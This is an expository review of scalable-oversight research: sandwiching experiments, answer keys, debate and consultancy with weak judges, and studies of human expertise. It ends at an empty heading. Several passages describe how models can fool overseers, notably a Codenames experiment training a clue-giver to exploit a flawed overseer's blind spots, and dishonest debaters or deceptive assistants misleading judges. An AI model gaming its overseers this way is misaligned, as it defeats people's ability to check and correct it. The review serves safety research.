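Researchers can learn little about a probability from a single event. One common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that didn't, so lower scores are better. Suppose each event in a set really has a 70% chance of happening. A forecaster who always answers 70% will average 0.21, while an overconfident one who always answers 90% will average 0.25. But the better forecaster scores worse whenever an event happens, and most of the events do. Researchers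 need about 84 independent events to tell the two forecasters apart with reasonable confidence (a difference of two standard errors).

Even when the outcome is a measurement, chance limits how accurately anyone could have predicted it. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 machine-learning experiments that had already run. They repeated 24 of the experiments nine times each to see how much the scores varied. On their scale, assuming that the previous score would repeat gave an error of 0.61, and even a perfect forecaster would have had an error of at least 0.21. Without the repeats, they might have attributed this unavoidable error to the models.

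If an evaluator rejects a research proposal and no one carries it out, there is no outcome to compare with the verdict. *IdeaTaste* (2026) instead compares proposals that models wrote from the literature up to 2025 with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. This provides plenty of data (more than 90,000 proposals), but it measures how closely a model anticipated other researchers' choices. A better idea that nobody else thought of would score badly, so the correct answers still come from expert opinion, though less obviously.

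### Experts who can only rule answers out

Sometimes no expert knows the right answer, but several can each rule out a wrong one. A cardiologist may be sure that a patient's illness isn't heart disease without knowing what it is. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate a model's accuracy from such partial labels.

Every question has *K* options, each belonging to a different specialist. For each question, the researchers pick one specialist at random and ask whether that person's option is the answer. A "yes" settles the question, while a "no" rules out only that option. Because the specialist is picked at random, every wrong option is equally likely to be the one ruled out.

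Now take the questions that received a "no". Let *A* be the model's accuracy and *q* the share of questions on which it picks the named option. When the model is right, it never picks that option. When it is wrong, it does so with probability 1/(*K* − 1). Therefore:

*q* = (1 − *A*)/(*K* − 1), which gives *A* = 1 − (*K* − 1)*q*

With four options, a model that picks the named option 10% of the time has an estimated accuracy of 1 − 3 × 0.1, or 70%. Yin and colleagues write the same formula in terms of how often the model doesn't pick the named option. The formula works even if the model keeps picking the same wrong answer, because the randomness comes from the choice of specialist.

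Partial labels carry less information than full ones. In the example, the standard error would be about 4.6 percentage points with 100 full labels and 9 points with 100 partial ones. Getting the same precision takes 1 + (*K* − 2)/*A* times as many partial labels, or about 386 for every 100 full labels in this case.

The estimate assumes that the named option is chosen at random and that specialists are right when they say no. If specialists choose for themselves what to rule out, they'll probably name an obviously wrong option that the model would avoid too, and the model will look better than it is. Even a small error rate among specialists can also distort the estimate a lot. If 5% of the "no" answers rule out the correct option by mistake, regardless of whether the model got the question right, *q* rises from 10% to 13% and the estimated accuracy falls from 70% to 61%.

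Yin and colleagues tested the estimator on benchmarks with known answers, which they used to generate the partial labels. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the small model GPT-5-nano scored 78.0% against the full answer key. Estimates from 300 partial labels averaged 77.0% over three runs, but their standard deviation between runs was 12.5 points, compared with 1.7 for 300 full labels. The estimator was less accurate when the task was sorting Japanese financial reports into 16 industries, because there were so many options and the model's accuracy was so low. Partial labels gave an estimate of 10.8%, compared with 19.4% from full labels, and the typical standard deviation within a run was over 16 points. Combining the estimates from both kinds of label, with more weight on the more precise one, gave steadier results.

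They also used partial labels to guide an automated search for better ways to organise AI agents. The resulting systems beat hand-designed ones on GPQA, mathematics and medical abstracts. These results support the arithmetic, but no real specialist ruled anything out, so the tests give no evidence of how often specialists would be wrong.

In a sandwiching experiment, this method could score a group of answers but not an individual answer. Researchers could check whether evaluators' confidence is justified by collecting partial labels for the answers the evaluators accepted with high confidence, then estimating accuracy within that group. The method also needs questions that can be divided by area of expertise. Yin and colleagues suggest debugging a large software service, where each team can say whether the fault lies in its own component.

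### Right answers reached by wrong methods

If the answer key contains only final answers, a lucky guess gets full marks. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) looked for solutions to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems in which models guessed, searched through candidates or recalled a formula instead of working through the step that the question was meant to test. An automatic judge found such shortcuts in 2.2% of solutions to easy textbook problems, 28.3% of those to competition problems and 37.4% of those to Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert-written questions. On the harder problems, the share of answers marked correct that relied on shortcuts ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1.

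The judge was a panel of AI models, which Ren and colleagues checked against experts' labels on 300 solutions. It agreed with the experts 75% of the time, missing 39% of the shortcuts they identified and wrongly flagging 17% of the sound solutions. The researchers call their shortcut rates lower bounds because the misses outnumbered the false alarms. That was true in the labelled sample, where about 35% of solutions contained a shortcut. At the same error rates, though, false alarms would outnumber misses wherever the true share was below about 30%, so some of the figures for stronger models could be too high. The increase in shortcuts with difficulty is more convincing, since the judge flagged almost nothing on the easy problems.

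The definition of a shortcut is also debatable. In one example, a model had to find six consecutive primes whose product was a given 32-digit number. It took the sixth root to estimate their size, then tried nearby primes until the product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because it bypasses the intended number theory. Yet a number has only one factorisation into primes, so the matching product proves that the answer is right. This is much less worrying for oversight than a formula that the model recalls only partly and never justifies.

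Their strongest evidence comes from telling three leading models to avoid shortcuts and allowing them to decline questions. Under the strictest instructions, ordinary accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, but the share of answers that were both correct and properly derived fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%. Most of the lost marks had therefore come from shortcuts.

In a sandwiching experiment, an evaluator who accepts a lucky guess gets the same score as one who followed a sound argument. That may be acceptable if people will only need the answer. It is a problem if the experiment is meant to show that evaluators can judge reasoning, because a model trained on their verdicts could learn to guess persuasively. Checking the reasoning in a sample of accepted answers would show how often evaluators accept lucky guesses, if experts agree on what counts as good reasoning.

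### When the experts disagree

Bowkis and colleagues place research tasks on a scale from crisp, where experts reliably agree on the right answer, to fuzzy, where reasonable experts may not. Proving a theorem is crisp, while deciding what a paper's results imply is fuzzy, even if every calculation in the paper is correct. Splitting a fuzzy question into smaller ones doesn't necessarily make them crisp. To judge whether a new AI model is safe, for example, someone may have to decide how much can be learned from an experiment on a different model that researchers deliberately trained to misbehave, and experts can disagree about that too.

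*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how much experienced AI safety researchers disagree about research proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and four researchers scored each set, discussed it in pairs and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the other pair, so researchers couldn't raise the measured agreement just by persuading their partners.

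Agreement was 53% before the discussions, barely above chance. It rose to 68% afterwards, counting only judgements the researchers made with strong confidence. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, while others came from misreading the proposal, which discussion can easily correct. For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five. Estimated agreement on these was 77%.

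The filtered answers make a better answer key than the raw opinions, but the filtering removes many of the close calls that make the task fuzzy. Answers that experts agree on can also be wrong. If most safety researchers overrate the same kind of proposal, discussion and confidence filters won't remove the error.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the benchmark 60% of the time, so experts still appear to be ahead on this task. TasteVal, where a model beat the experts, covers a different part of research and has tasks that are much easier to score. But the type of answer key may also contribute to the difference. TasteVal scores experiments by their results, while TASTE scores models by how well they match researchers' opinions, so a model with better judgement than the researchers would lose points whenever it disagreed with them. Researchers could test this by carrying out a sample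 of the proposals, including some that were rated poorly, and checking whether the ratings predicted which ones worked.

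## Ways to make the evaluator weaker than the model

Even with a good answer key, an experiment needs evaluators who can't work out the answers unaided. Experts who oversee superhuman AI will probably face several problems at once. They will know less than the model and have read less, they won't have time to check all its output, and some of its reasoning will be too hard for them to follow. The model's aims may also conflict with theirs. Most experiments imitate only one or two of these problems, using one of five handicaps.

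| Handicap | What the evaluator loses | What the evaluator keeps | What it imitates | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | Facts and training in a field | General reasoning and common sense | Models that know things no overseer has learned | Reasoning too hard for the overseer to follow |
| Hidden evidence | A text or data that the model can see | All knowledge and skill | Models that have read more than any overseer could | Evidence the overseer could read but not understand |
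| Short time | Time to read and check | Knowledge, skill and access to the evidence | Output too long to check in full | Output that extra time wouldn't make clear |
| Smaller model in place of a person | Some general ability | Wide factual knowledge | An overseer who is weaker at many things at once | Human judgement and, usually, any conflict of aims |
| Built-in flaw | One part of the judging, chosen by the researchers | Everything else | A systematic error that a model could learn to exploit | Errors the researchers didn't think of |

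In Cotra's original examples, the evaluator is weaker than the model because they lack knowledge. This handicap is realistic, since the evaluator is an ordinary person, but it is hard to control. Participants may already know an answer, look it up, or need only a single fact that they can use as soon as the model supplies it. In contrast, someone who lacks a skill, such as following a long proof, can't learn it from a short conversation.

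Hiding evidence from the evaluator is easier to control, because researchers choose exactly what to withhold. They can also measure how much this weakens the evaluator by showing the missing text to a similar evaluator and comparing their performance.

Bowman and colleagues limited evaluators' time by giving them five minutes with a long story. Zhou and colleagues likewise describe software users as short of time, mental effort and expertise. A hurried evaluator can still turn to the page the model cites and read around it, while an evaluator who can't see the text has to rely on the passages the model quotes. Limiting time is therefore closer than hiding the text to the problem of reviewing a million lines of code, though the code might also be too complicated to understand in any amount of time.

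### Debate with hidden evidence

Researchers have run debates both with and without hidden evidence, so debate offers a test of whether the handicap changes the conclusion.

The earliest results were discouraging. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues held debates between people about QuALITY stories, with judges who didn't have full access to the text. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) reports that neither one-turn nor two-turn debates significantly improved the judges' accuracy. In 2023, Michael and colleagues also hid the story from the judge and found that debate worked with strong human debaters but not with GPT-4 debaters. Hiding evidence from the judge isn't enough to ensure that debate helps, because the debaters also have to be good at finding and presenting that evidence.

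Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, produced better debates with language models. Each question, also from QuALITY, came with the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo argued for three rounds. The model wrote 16 drafts of each argument, and another model picked the most persuasive. The debaters could quote the story, and a tool marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text exactly. The 21 human judges had passed a training and selection phase.

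| Percentage correct | No help | Consultancy | Debate | With the full story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human judges | 60 | 78 | 88 | at least 89 (estimate) |
| Model judges | 48 | 54 | 76 | 92.5 |

Dividing the gain from debate by the gain from reading the story gives the share of the lost accuracy that debate restores. This is about 60% for the models and (88 − 60)/(89 − 60), or 97%, for people. The true share for people is probably lower, because 89% is a cautious estimate of how well they do with the story.

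Much of the benefit came from the quotations. The model judges became less accurate when Khan and colleagues removed the quotations, and they did better with quotations alone than with both quotations and arguments. The debates therefore helped partly by giving judges back the most useful pieces of the hidden text. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a different story and the judge would have no way to tell. They also point out that their debaters' only advantage over the judges was being able to see the text.

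Another finding is more encouraging for debate. Model judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. Persuasiveness apparently helped the honest debater more than the dishonest one. This result may also depend on quotations, since the story contains more support for the right answer than for the wrong one.

### Debate with nothing hidden

Kenton and colleagues compared the two situations in one experiment. They used 128 questions from each of nine tasks, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debater and four models, including Gemini 1.5 Pro itself, as judges. In three tasks, the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see. In the other six, on subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. GPQA appeared in both forms, and in the hidden-evidence version the debaters could read and quote an expert's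 explanation of the right answer.

Debate generally beat consultancy in both situations, but Kenton and colleagues note that consultancy is a weak baseline because half of the consultants argued for a wrong answer. Comparing debate with the judge's own unaided answers is a stricter test. When the article was hidden, debate improved on these answers for every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B, although letting judges read the article worked better still.

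On text-only tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge, debate helped GPT-3.5 as a judge (p = 0.037) and made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro. Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse with debate than when judging alone.

Some of the failed debates suggest why. One task, PrOntoQA, is to work out what follows from a list of simple statements such as "Fae is a cat". Kenton and colleagues read 12 PrOntoQA debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly, and attributed 11 of the verdicts to the judge's logical errors. In many of them, the honest debater had correctly pointed out the flaw in the opponent's argument. Pointing out a logical error doesn't help a judge who can't see why it is an error, whereas a judge who is only missing a page of a story can use a quotation from it.

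Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when debate helps if nothing is hidden from the judge. A stronger model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and defended its solution. Another copy of that model, acting as critic, then agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. Consultancy used the same setup without the critic. Neither the solver nor the critic had to defend an answer it would have rejected, which makes this consultancy a fairer comparison than one with assigned wrong answers.

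Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1. The F1 score for "correct" verdicts combines the share of those verdicts that were right with the share of correct solutions that the judge recognised. Macro-F1 averages this with the same score for "incorrect" verdicts. If 70% of solutions are correct, a judge that approves everything has an accuracy of 70% but a macro-F1 of only 41%, because it never catches a wrong solution.

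| Task | Stronger model (solves alone) | Judge (solves alone) | Change in macro-F1, debate against consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | +14.0 points |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | +1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | −0.2 |
| Logic puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | +14.0 |
| Logic puzzles | Opus 4.6 (61%) | Opus 4.5 (29%) | +15.7 |

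The two small changes could easily be due to chance. The largest Qwen model and gpt-oss-120B were better than their judges at solving problems by almost the same margin, yet only the Qwen judge benefited. Elasky and colleagues found that in the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two pairs, the critic had no clear advantage and the judge mostly stopped checking. When gpt-oss-20B reached a correct verdict, it had worked through the solution itself in 67–82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one.

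Five pairs are too few to establish a rule. The critic's advantage and the judge's checking also always occurred together, so the experiment can't show whether either would be enough alone. The gain for the largest Qwen model fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. Later rounds of argument added almost nothing, so the benefit came from a single competent second opinion that the judge checked.

So the choice of handicap affects the conclusion. Debate has helped most when evidence was hidden from the evaluator, and less reliably when it wasn't. The studies also differ in their models and debate rules, but Kenton and colleagues found the same contrast when they held both fixed. An experiment that hides evidence will probably overestimate how much debate helps evaluators who lack skill.

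### Weaker models in place of people

Kenton, Elasky and their colleagues used only models as judges. Samuel Bowman, who led the 2022 sandwiching experiment, argued that same year for replacing human participants with weaker models, which he called artificial sandwiching. An experiment with people usually takes several weeks to set up, each question can take a participant tens of minutes, and researchers may have to revise the procedure many times. With a weaker model as the participant, they can try a new idea in a few hours. They can also use any task that some weakened model can't do alone, as long as that model is still good enough to attempt the overseer's job.

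In one of Bowman's examples, a small model judges a debate between larger ones. In another, a model that can process only short texts questions a model that can read the whole document. He meant these experiments as quick trials of ideas that people would test later.

Bowman also raised the main objection, which is that a small and a large version of the same model may differ only in ability. If they have the same aims, the small model should accept the large one's answer without any oversight.

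Always accepting the large model's answer is a hard strategy for a small model to beat. Suppose the large model is right on 80% of two-option questions. A small model that catches half of the errors gains 10 points of accuracy, but loses them all if it also overrules one in eight of the right answers. An experiment like this rewards the small model for trusting the large one, which would be a bad lesson if the large model might be trying to deceive its overseer.

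Researchers can create a conflict by telling a model to argue for a wrong answer, as most debate experiments do. Bowman noted that this restricts researchers to methods built around opposing sides. It may also make the errors too easy to catch. Kenton and colleagues compared consultants who were assigned a wrong answer to defend with consultants who had picked the wrong answer themselves. Judges were less accurate when the consultant had picked the answer, probably because questions that mislead a strong model are harder than average.

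Readers of Bowman's proposal suggested other ways to separate the two models' aims. One would give the small model a hidden goal that it has to get the large model to carry out, much as the simulated users in Zhou and colleagues' website experiment had a specification to communicate. Another would have a weak chess player consult a strong program that occasionally recommends a move from a second program, trained to lose in ways that only a good player would notice. The weak player would have to learn when to take the advice. This creates a real conflict, but the bad advice comes at random, whereas a scheming adviser would choose when to give it.

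### Evaluators with a built-in flaw

A deliberately flawed evaluator lets researchers decide exactly what the overseer gets wrong. A project mentored by Julian Michael did this with a simplified version of the word game Codenames. A small language model sees six good words and four bad ones and gives a clue. A program guesses words in order of similarity to the clue and stops at the first bad one. The true score is the number of good words the program guesses.

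The overseer is also a program, which predicts the score by comparing words with the clue. The researchers gave it specific flaws. A negligent overseer ignores some of the bad words, while a lazy one doesn't go through the good words. They then tried two forms of help:

- In consultancy, the clue-giver lists the words it is aiming at, so a lazy overseer doesn't have to find them.
- In critiques, a second model names a bad word that it expects the program to guess too early, so a negligent overseer doesn't have to look for it.

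Each method fully made up for the flaw it addressed, but this followed from how the researchers had written the code. Neither method helped an overseer whose comparisons were biased.

The more informative part of the project tested how easily a model could exploit the flaws. The researchers trained the clue-giver on this reward:

*R* = *R*ₒ + *α*(*R*ₒ − *R*ᵣ)

Here *R*ₒ is the flawed overseer's score and *R*ᵣ is the score from an overseer without the flaw. When *α* is zero, the model is rewarded only for the flawed overseer's score. As *α* rises, the reward increasingly favors answers that this overseer overrates. In the basic version, where the overseer missed one of the four bad words, an *α* of 0.375 lowered the true score by about 0.65 words but the overseer's score by only 0.05. In consultancy, the overseer missed two bad words, and even an *α* of 0.75 lowered the true score by only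 about 0.3.

This reward creates a conflict of aims, which using a smaller model alone does not, and it shows how much pressure a method can withstand. It also requires researchers to state which weakness their method is meant to cover. Whether the result applies to people depends on whether they have that weakness, and a tired reviewer's mistakes are much less predictable than those of a program that always skips the same two words.

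### People and models judging the same debates

Carro and colleagues tested both kinds of evaluator on little-known scientific developments, without hiding any evidence. They recruited about 690 people online and kept 507 after exclusions. Each participant first chose between a true and a false view of a general topic, then between two specific statements about it, and rated their confidence. After reading a three-round debate or questioning a consultant, they answered again. The researchers told them not to look anything up.

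| Method | Sample | Correct before | Correct after | Adjusted *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| Consultancy | 80 people | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| Debate, then a different question on the same topic | 89 people | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 (against chance) |
| Debate, majority vote | 72 groups of three | 43.1% | 62.5% | 0.028 |
| Debate, confidence-weighted vote | 72 groups of three | 45.8% | 65.3% | 0.028 |

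The debate group's low starting point complicates the result. Random guessing between two statements gives 50%, so a group that starts at 41.3% would tend to rise even if everybody just guessed again. But the percentages imply that 19 of the 54 people who started with the wrong answer corrected it (35%), while only 4 of the 38 who started with the right answer abandoned it (11%). Guessing again wouldn't produce such a difference. In the consultancy group, 16 of 39 people corrected a wrong answer (41%) and 18 of 41 abandoned a right one (44%). Consultants therefore changed many people's answers, but didn't correct wrong answers at a higher rate than they led people to abandon right ones. They also raised average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100, more than debate did.

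The size of the gain from debate is uncertain. A rough 95% interval runs from 7 to 26 points, and the final accuracy of 57.6% isn't clearly better than chance. Two other groups also read debates and answered again before discussing them. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% in one group and from 50.5% to 54.3% in the other. Across all three groups, 324 people in total, it rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. This gain of about 10 points, with an interval of roughly 5 to 16, is probably a better estimate than the headline 16 points.

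The voting results come from a reanalysis of answers that 216 people from these three groups had already given alone. Carro and colleagues sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 artificial trios and counted their answers as votes. Weighting votes by confidence produced the right answer in 47 trios, against 45 for a simple majority, so there is little evidence that the weighting helped. The interval for the simple majority's final accuracy is wide, about 51% to 74%.

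Voting appears to help more than debate alone partly because of how majorities work. If three people are each right with probability *p*, independently of one another, the majority is right with probability:

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

The majority's accuracy is higher than individual accuracy, *p*, when *p* is above one half and lower when it is below. If *p* rises from 47% to 60%, for example, the majority's accuracy rises from about 46% to 65%. Carro and colleagues observed these same gains of 13 points for individuals and 19 for groups. Voting thus magnified an improvement that debate had already produced, and it would magnify a shared mistake in the same way. Discussion didn't improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2% when people talked in small groups after reading a debate, though they became more confident.

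When the larger model evaluators relied on their own knowledge, they started at about 85% accuracy or higher, and only GPT-5.2 improved significantly. Gemma-3-4B, a small model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The researchers also gave models a deliberate flaw by instructing them to believe either the true or the false view of each topic, which brought their starting accuracy close to 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro then rose from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o from 53.8% to 60.9%, gains close to those of the 324 people. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 barely changed. The instructions may have made these results harder to interpret, since they told models to answer from the assigned view but also to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Voting among copies of Claude Sonnet 4 didn't significantly improve accuracy, and seven copies did no better than three.

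### When a model can stand in for a person

Carro and colleagues conclude that debate helps people but not, in most settings, weaker models. The models' higher starting accuracy could account for part of that difference, and a simple formula gives a rough idea of how much. Let *s* be the share of evaluators who start with the right answer, *c* the share of wrong answers that debate corrects, and *d* the share of right answers that it spoils. The change in accuracy is:

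(1 − *s*)*c* − *sd*

Debate helps only if *s*, the share of initial answers that are right, is below *c*/(*c* + *d*), where *c* is the share of wrong answers that debate corrects and *d* is the share of right answers that it turns wrong. Among the 324 people, *c* was about 0.35 and *d* about 0.16, so debate would stop helping once 69% of people started with the right answer. If they had started at 85.3%, like Claude Sonnet 4, they would have fallen to about 77%, compared with 78.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.

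The calculation assumes that *c* and *d* stay the same as people learn more. But people who know an answer would probably abandon it less often than people who guessed it, so the fall would be smaller. A high starting point also doesn't guarantee failure, since GPT-5.2 improved from a similar one.

Khan and colleagues hid the evidence from both human and model judges. Both groups were most accurate with debate, less accurate with consultancy and least accurate without help. But consultancy raised accuracy by 18 points for people and only 6 for models, and letting judges question the debaters made models less accurate without affecting people. When nothing is hidden, even the ranking of methods can depend on the evaluator, since Claude Sonnet 4 did no better with debate than with consultancy.

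Kenton and Elasky's results with model judges, whether good or bad, therefore don't establish whether people would benefit. Before relying on model evaluators, researchers could give people and models the same small set of debates, on questions that the models can't answer from memory. They should compare *c* and *d* separately, because two evaluators can reach the same final accuracy even if one corrects many errors and spoils many right answers while the other rarely changes its answer. If both rates are similar for people and the model, the model is a reasonable choice for trying out many versions of a method before testing the best ones on people. If people abandon right answers much more often than the model does, trials with the model will favour methods that mislead people.

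## How expert knowledge is organised and which fields have it

Non-experts in a sandwiching experiment lack experts' skills as well as their factual knowledge. Two of the best-known psychology experiments comparing experts with beginners suggest that experts recognise familiar patterns at a glance and classify problems differently before solving them. An oversight method that only supplies missing facts may not help someone who lacks either ability.

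### Chess positions, real and scrambled

The psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that chess masters consider about as many moves as weaker players, perhaps fewer, but think of good moves more readily. Masters could also rebuild a position almost perfectly after looking at it for five seconds.

Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated the memory test with a master, a strong amateur and a beginner. Some positions came from real games, and others had the pieces from a real position scattered at random. The bottom row of the table uses estimates that Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, read off the original graph.

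| Pieces placed correctly after one look | Master | Strong amateur | Beginner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real middle game (24–26 pieces) | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| Real endgame (12–15 pieces) | 8 | 7 | 4 |
| Scrambled middle game | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |

A chess master remembered four times as many pieces as a beginner in positions from real middle games but had no advantage on scrambled boards, so better general memory couldn't explain the difference.

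Chase and Simon proposed that players remember groups of pieces, which they called chunks. Players put pieces down in quick bursts, and the researchers treated a pause of two seconds or more as the boundary between chunks. In middle games, the master's first chunk averaged 3.8 pieces and the beginner's 2.4. More than three-quarters of the master's chunks were of three familiar types: chains of pawns, the pieces around a castled king, and clusters of one colour.

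The theory also predicted that all players would hold about the same number of chunks and differ only in chunk size. But the master recalled more chunks too (7.7 per middle-game position against 5.3). Chase and Simon suggested that the master might link chunks into larger structures or fill in some pieces from general knowledge of the game.

The 1973 study tested three players, too few to show that skill makes no difference on scrambled boards. Gobet and Simon found 13 experiments that had used such boards, and the strongest group remembered more than the weakest in all but the 1973 study. The advantage is small, though. A player rated 400 points higher, who should score about 91% in a match, remembers roughly one more piece on a scrambled board and five more on a board from a real game. Stronger players probably do better on scrambled boards because a few familiar groups of pieces remain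 by chance, and they know more groups.

The same pattern appears in other fields. Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, found that experts remembered scrambled material better in 49 of 55 experiments across games, music, programming and sport. The correlation between expertise and recall was 0.41, or 0.29 after correcting for unpublished results, so expertise accounts for about 8% to 17% of the variation in recall.

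Scrambled material is still a useful control in an oversight experiment, because experts and non-experts may differ in general ability as well as in training. Gobet and Simon saw no sign of such a difference in ability in chess, but *Checking the academic selection argument* (Sala, Burgoyne and colleagues, 2017), a later meta-analysis, found that chess players outscore non-players on tests related to intelligence. If experts keep most of their lead when the material is scrambled, specialist knowledge probably isn't the main reason for it.

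### Sorting physics problems

A physicist has to recognise a situation, as a chess player does, and also decide what kind of problem it is. In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) asked eight physics PhD students and eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics to sort 24 textbook mechanics problems, each typed on a card, by how they would solve them. Both groups had to sort the cards without using pencil and paper.

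The two groups made almost the same number of piles (8.4 and 8.6 on average) but used different criteria. All eight undergraduates put together two problems about rotating discs, and seven put together two about blocks on slopes. The PhD students mostly sorted by physical law. Six of the eight paired two problems that looked nothing alike but could both be solved with conservation of energy. The PhD students also took longer, at 45 seconds per problem against 30, perhaps because finding the law takes more thought than noticing a slope.

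Chi and colleagues then wrote 20 new problems in which the same objects appeared in problems that required different laws, including two problems that were identical except for the final question. A novice again sorted by object, and labelled two problems "Conservation of Energy" because they mentioned energy, although both required conservation of momentum. A physics professor sorted all but one of the problems by the law the researchers had intended. A fourth-year student sorted by law but split the problems about forces into separate piles by object.

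These are single cases, so they illustrate the idea rather than test it. Another part of the study is more useful for oversight. Eight experts and eight novices circled the words that helped them judge how hard each problem was. The experts circled fewer words, nearly all of which the novices also circled. The novices could find the relevant words but apparently couldn't draw the experts' conclusions from them, such as that no outside force acts on the system. Kenton and colleagues' model judges had a similar problem with logical errors that an honest debater had pointed out.

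### Attempts to repeat the sorting experiment

The physics result is famous but hard to reproduce. *An empirical approach to interpreting card-sorting data* (Wolf, Dougherty and Kortemeyer, 2012) reports that attempts to repeat it usually fail, according to an informal survey of researchers, and that the failures go unpublished. In the paper's own experiment, 18 professors and 23 students sorted 50 problems. The largest difference was between "stackers" and "spreaders" (the names suggest people who make a few big piles and people who make many small ones). This difference was independent of expertise, which explained less of the variation.

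The choice of problems also affects whether a study finds a difference between experts and novices. Wolf and colleagues describe an earlier study in which Veldhuis gave four sets of problems to 94 introductory students and 20 professors. The two sets of ordinary textbook problems led to no clear conclusion. The expected difference appeared only in the other two, which Veldhuis had built as a grid, with each problem combining one object and one law.

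*Assessing Expertise in Introductory Physics Using Categorization Task* (Mason and Singh, 2016) tested about 400 introductory students, 21 graduate students and seven professors. One class of 109 students sorted a set that included the only seven problems from the 1981 study that could still be identified. None of the eight undergraduates in 1981 had used linear kinematics (the description of motion in a straight line) as a category, but 44% of this class used it for the seven old problems. If 44% were the true rate in 1981, the chance that none of eight students would use the category is about 1%.

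So small numbers alone don't explain the disagreement well. But the rest of the problems were different, and Wolf and colleagues suggest that teaching may have changed in response to the original study. The 1981 experiment also used PhD students as its experts, whereas Mason and Singh found that professors sorted much better than graduate students, and that many introductory students sorted as well as graduate students.

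Experts probably do see problems differently from novices, but the difference is less sharp than textbooks suggest, and it can disappear when the problems don't force people to choose between sorting by appearance and sorting by principle. With harder material, experts may also disagree about how to categorise the problems. Wolf and colleagues report that when professors sorted problems in quantum mechanics, members of the panel grading the results sometimes preferred another person's categories to their own. If experts hold several views of a problem, an experimenter has no single expert view to score an evaluator's against.

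### Why skill seldom transfers

If expertise consists largely of patterns and categories from one field, it should help little in another. *Emergence is Overrated* (Kilov, 2026) collects evidence for this. Neurologists diagnose heart cases poorly. Radiologists, who spend their careers searching images, are no better than other people at finding the hidden character in *Where's Waldo?* pictures. Surgeons' years of practice didn't predict their scores on a keyhole surgery simulator, though this is weak evidence because simulator scores predict real surgical performance poorly.

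Expertise can even make it harder to adapt to new rules. When researchers changed the rules of bridge, better players had more trouble adapting than weaker ones. Expert accountants likewise struggled more than novices to apply a tax law that replaced an old one. Kilov chose these studies to argue that human expertise is mostly a large collection of specialised routines, so the selection may overstate how rarely skill transfers. But GPQA's results are also consistent with limited transfer, since skilled non-experts with expertise in other fields scored only a little above chance.

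People sometimes fail to transfer what they know to a new problem because they don't notice that it applies. In a 1980 experiment by Gick and Holyoak that Kilov describes, participants had to destroy a stomach tumour with rays without harming the tissue around it. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Some participants had first read about a general who captured a fortress by splitting an army into small groups that arrived by different roads. In one version of the experiment, 3 of 15 participants found the solution without a hint. In another, 76% produced a complete or partial solution when the researchers told them to use the story.

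An AI assistant could easily provide a hint, so non-experts might do much better with one than their unaided scores suggest. But a deceptive assistant could just as easily suggest a misleading comparison. Hints also don't help everyone. In a later study of mathematics problems, only 50–68% of students succeeded even after the researchers told them exactly which numbers in the old problem matched those in the new one.

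Progress within a field can be uneven too. Psychologists have found an "intermediate effect" in medicine, where advanced students often recall more of a written case than either beginners or experienced doctors, although the doctors are better at diagnosis. The usual explanation is that doctors group many details under one clinical concept, such as sepsis, and don't need to remember each symptom. Students know which details could matter but still have to reason through them.

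In chess, by contrast, recall of real positions rises steadily with skill. A memory test that ranks chess players correctly would therefore rank some medical students above their teachers. The steps from novice to expert are not all alike, which weakens one argument for sandwiching. Cotra hoped that a method that worked for people at several levels of ability would keep working above the human level. But if people gain different things in going from novice to student than from student to specialist, a method's success at the first step is weaker evidence that it will work at the next.

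### Which fields have real experts

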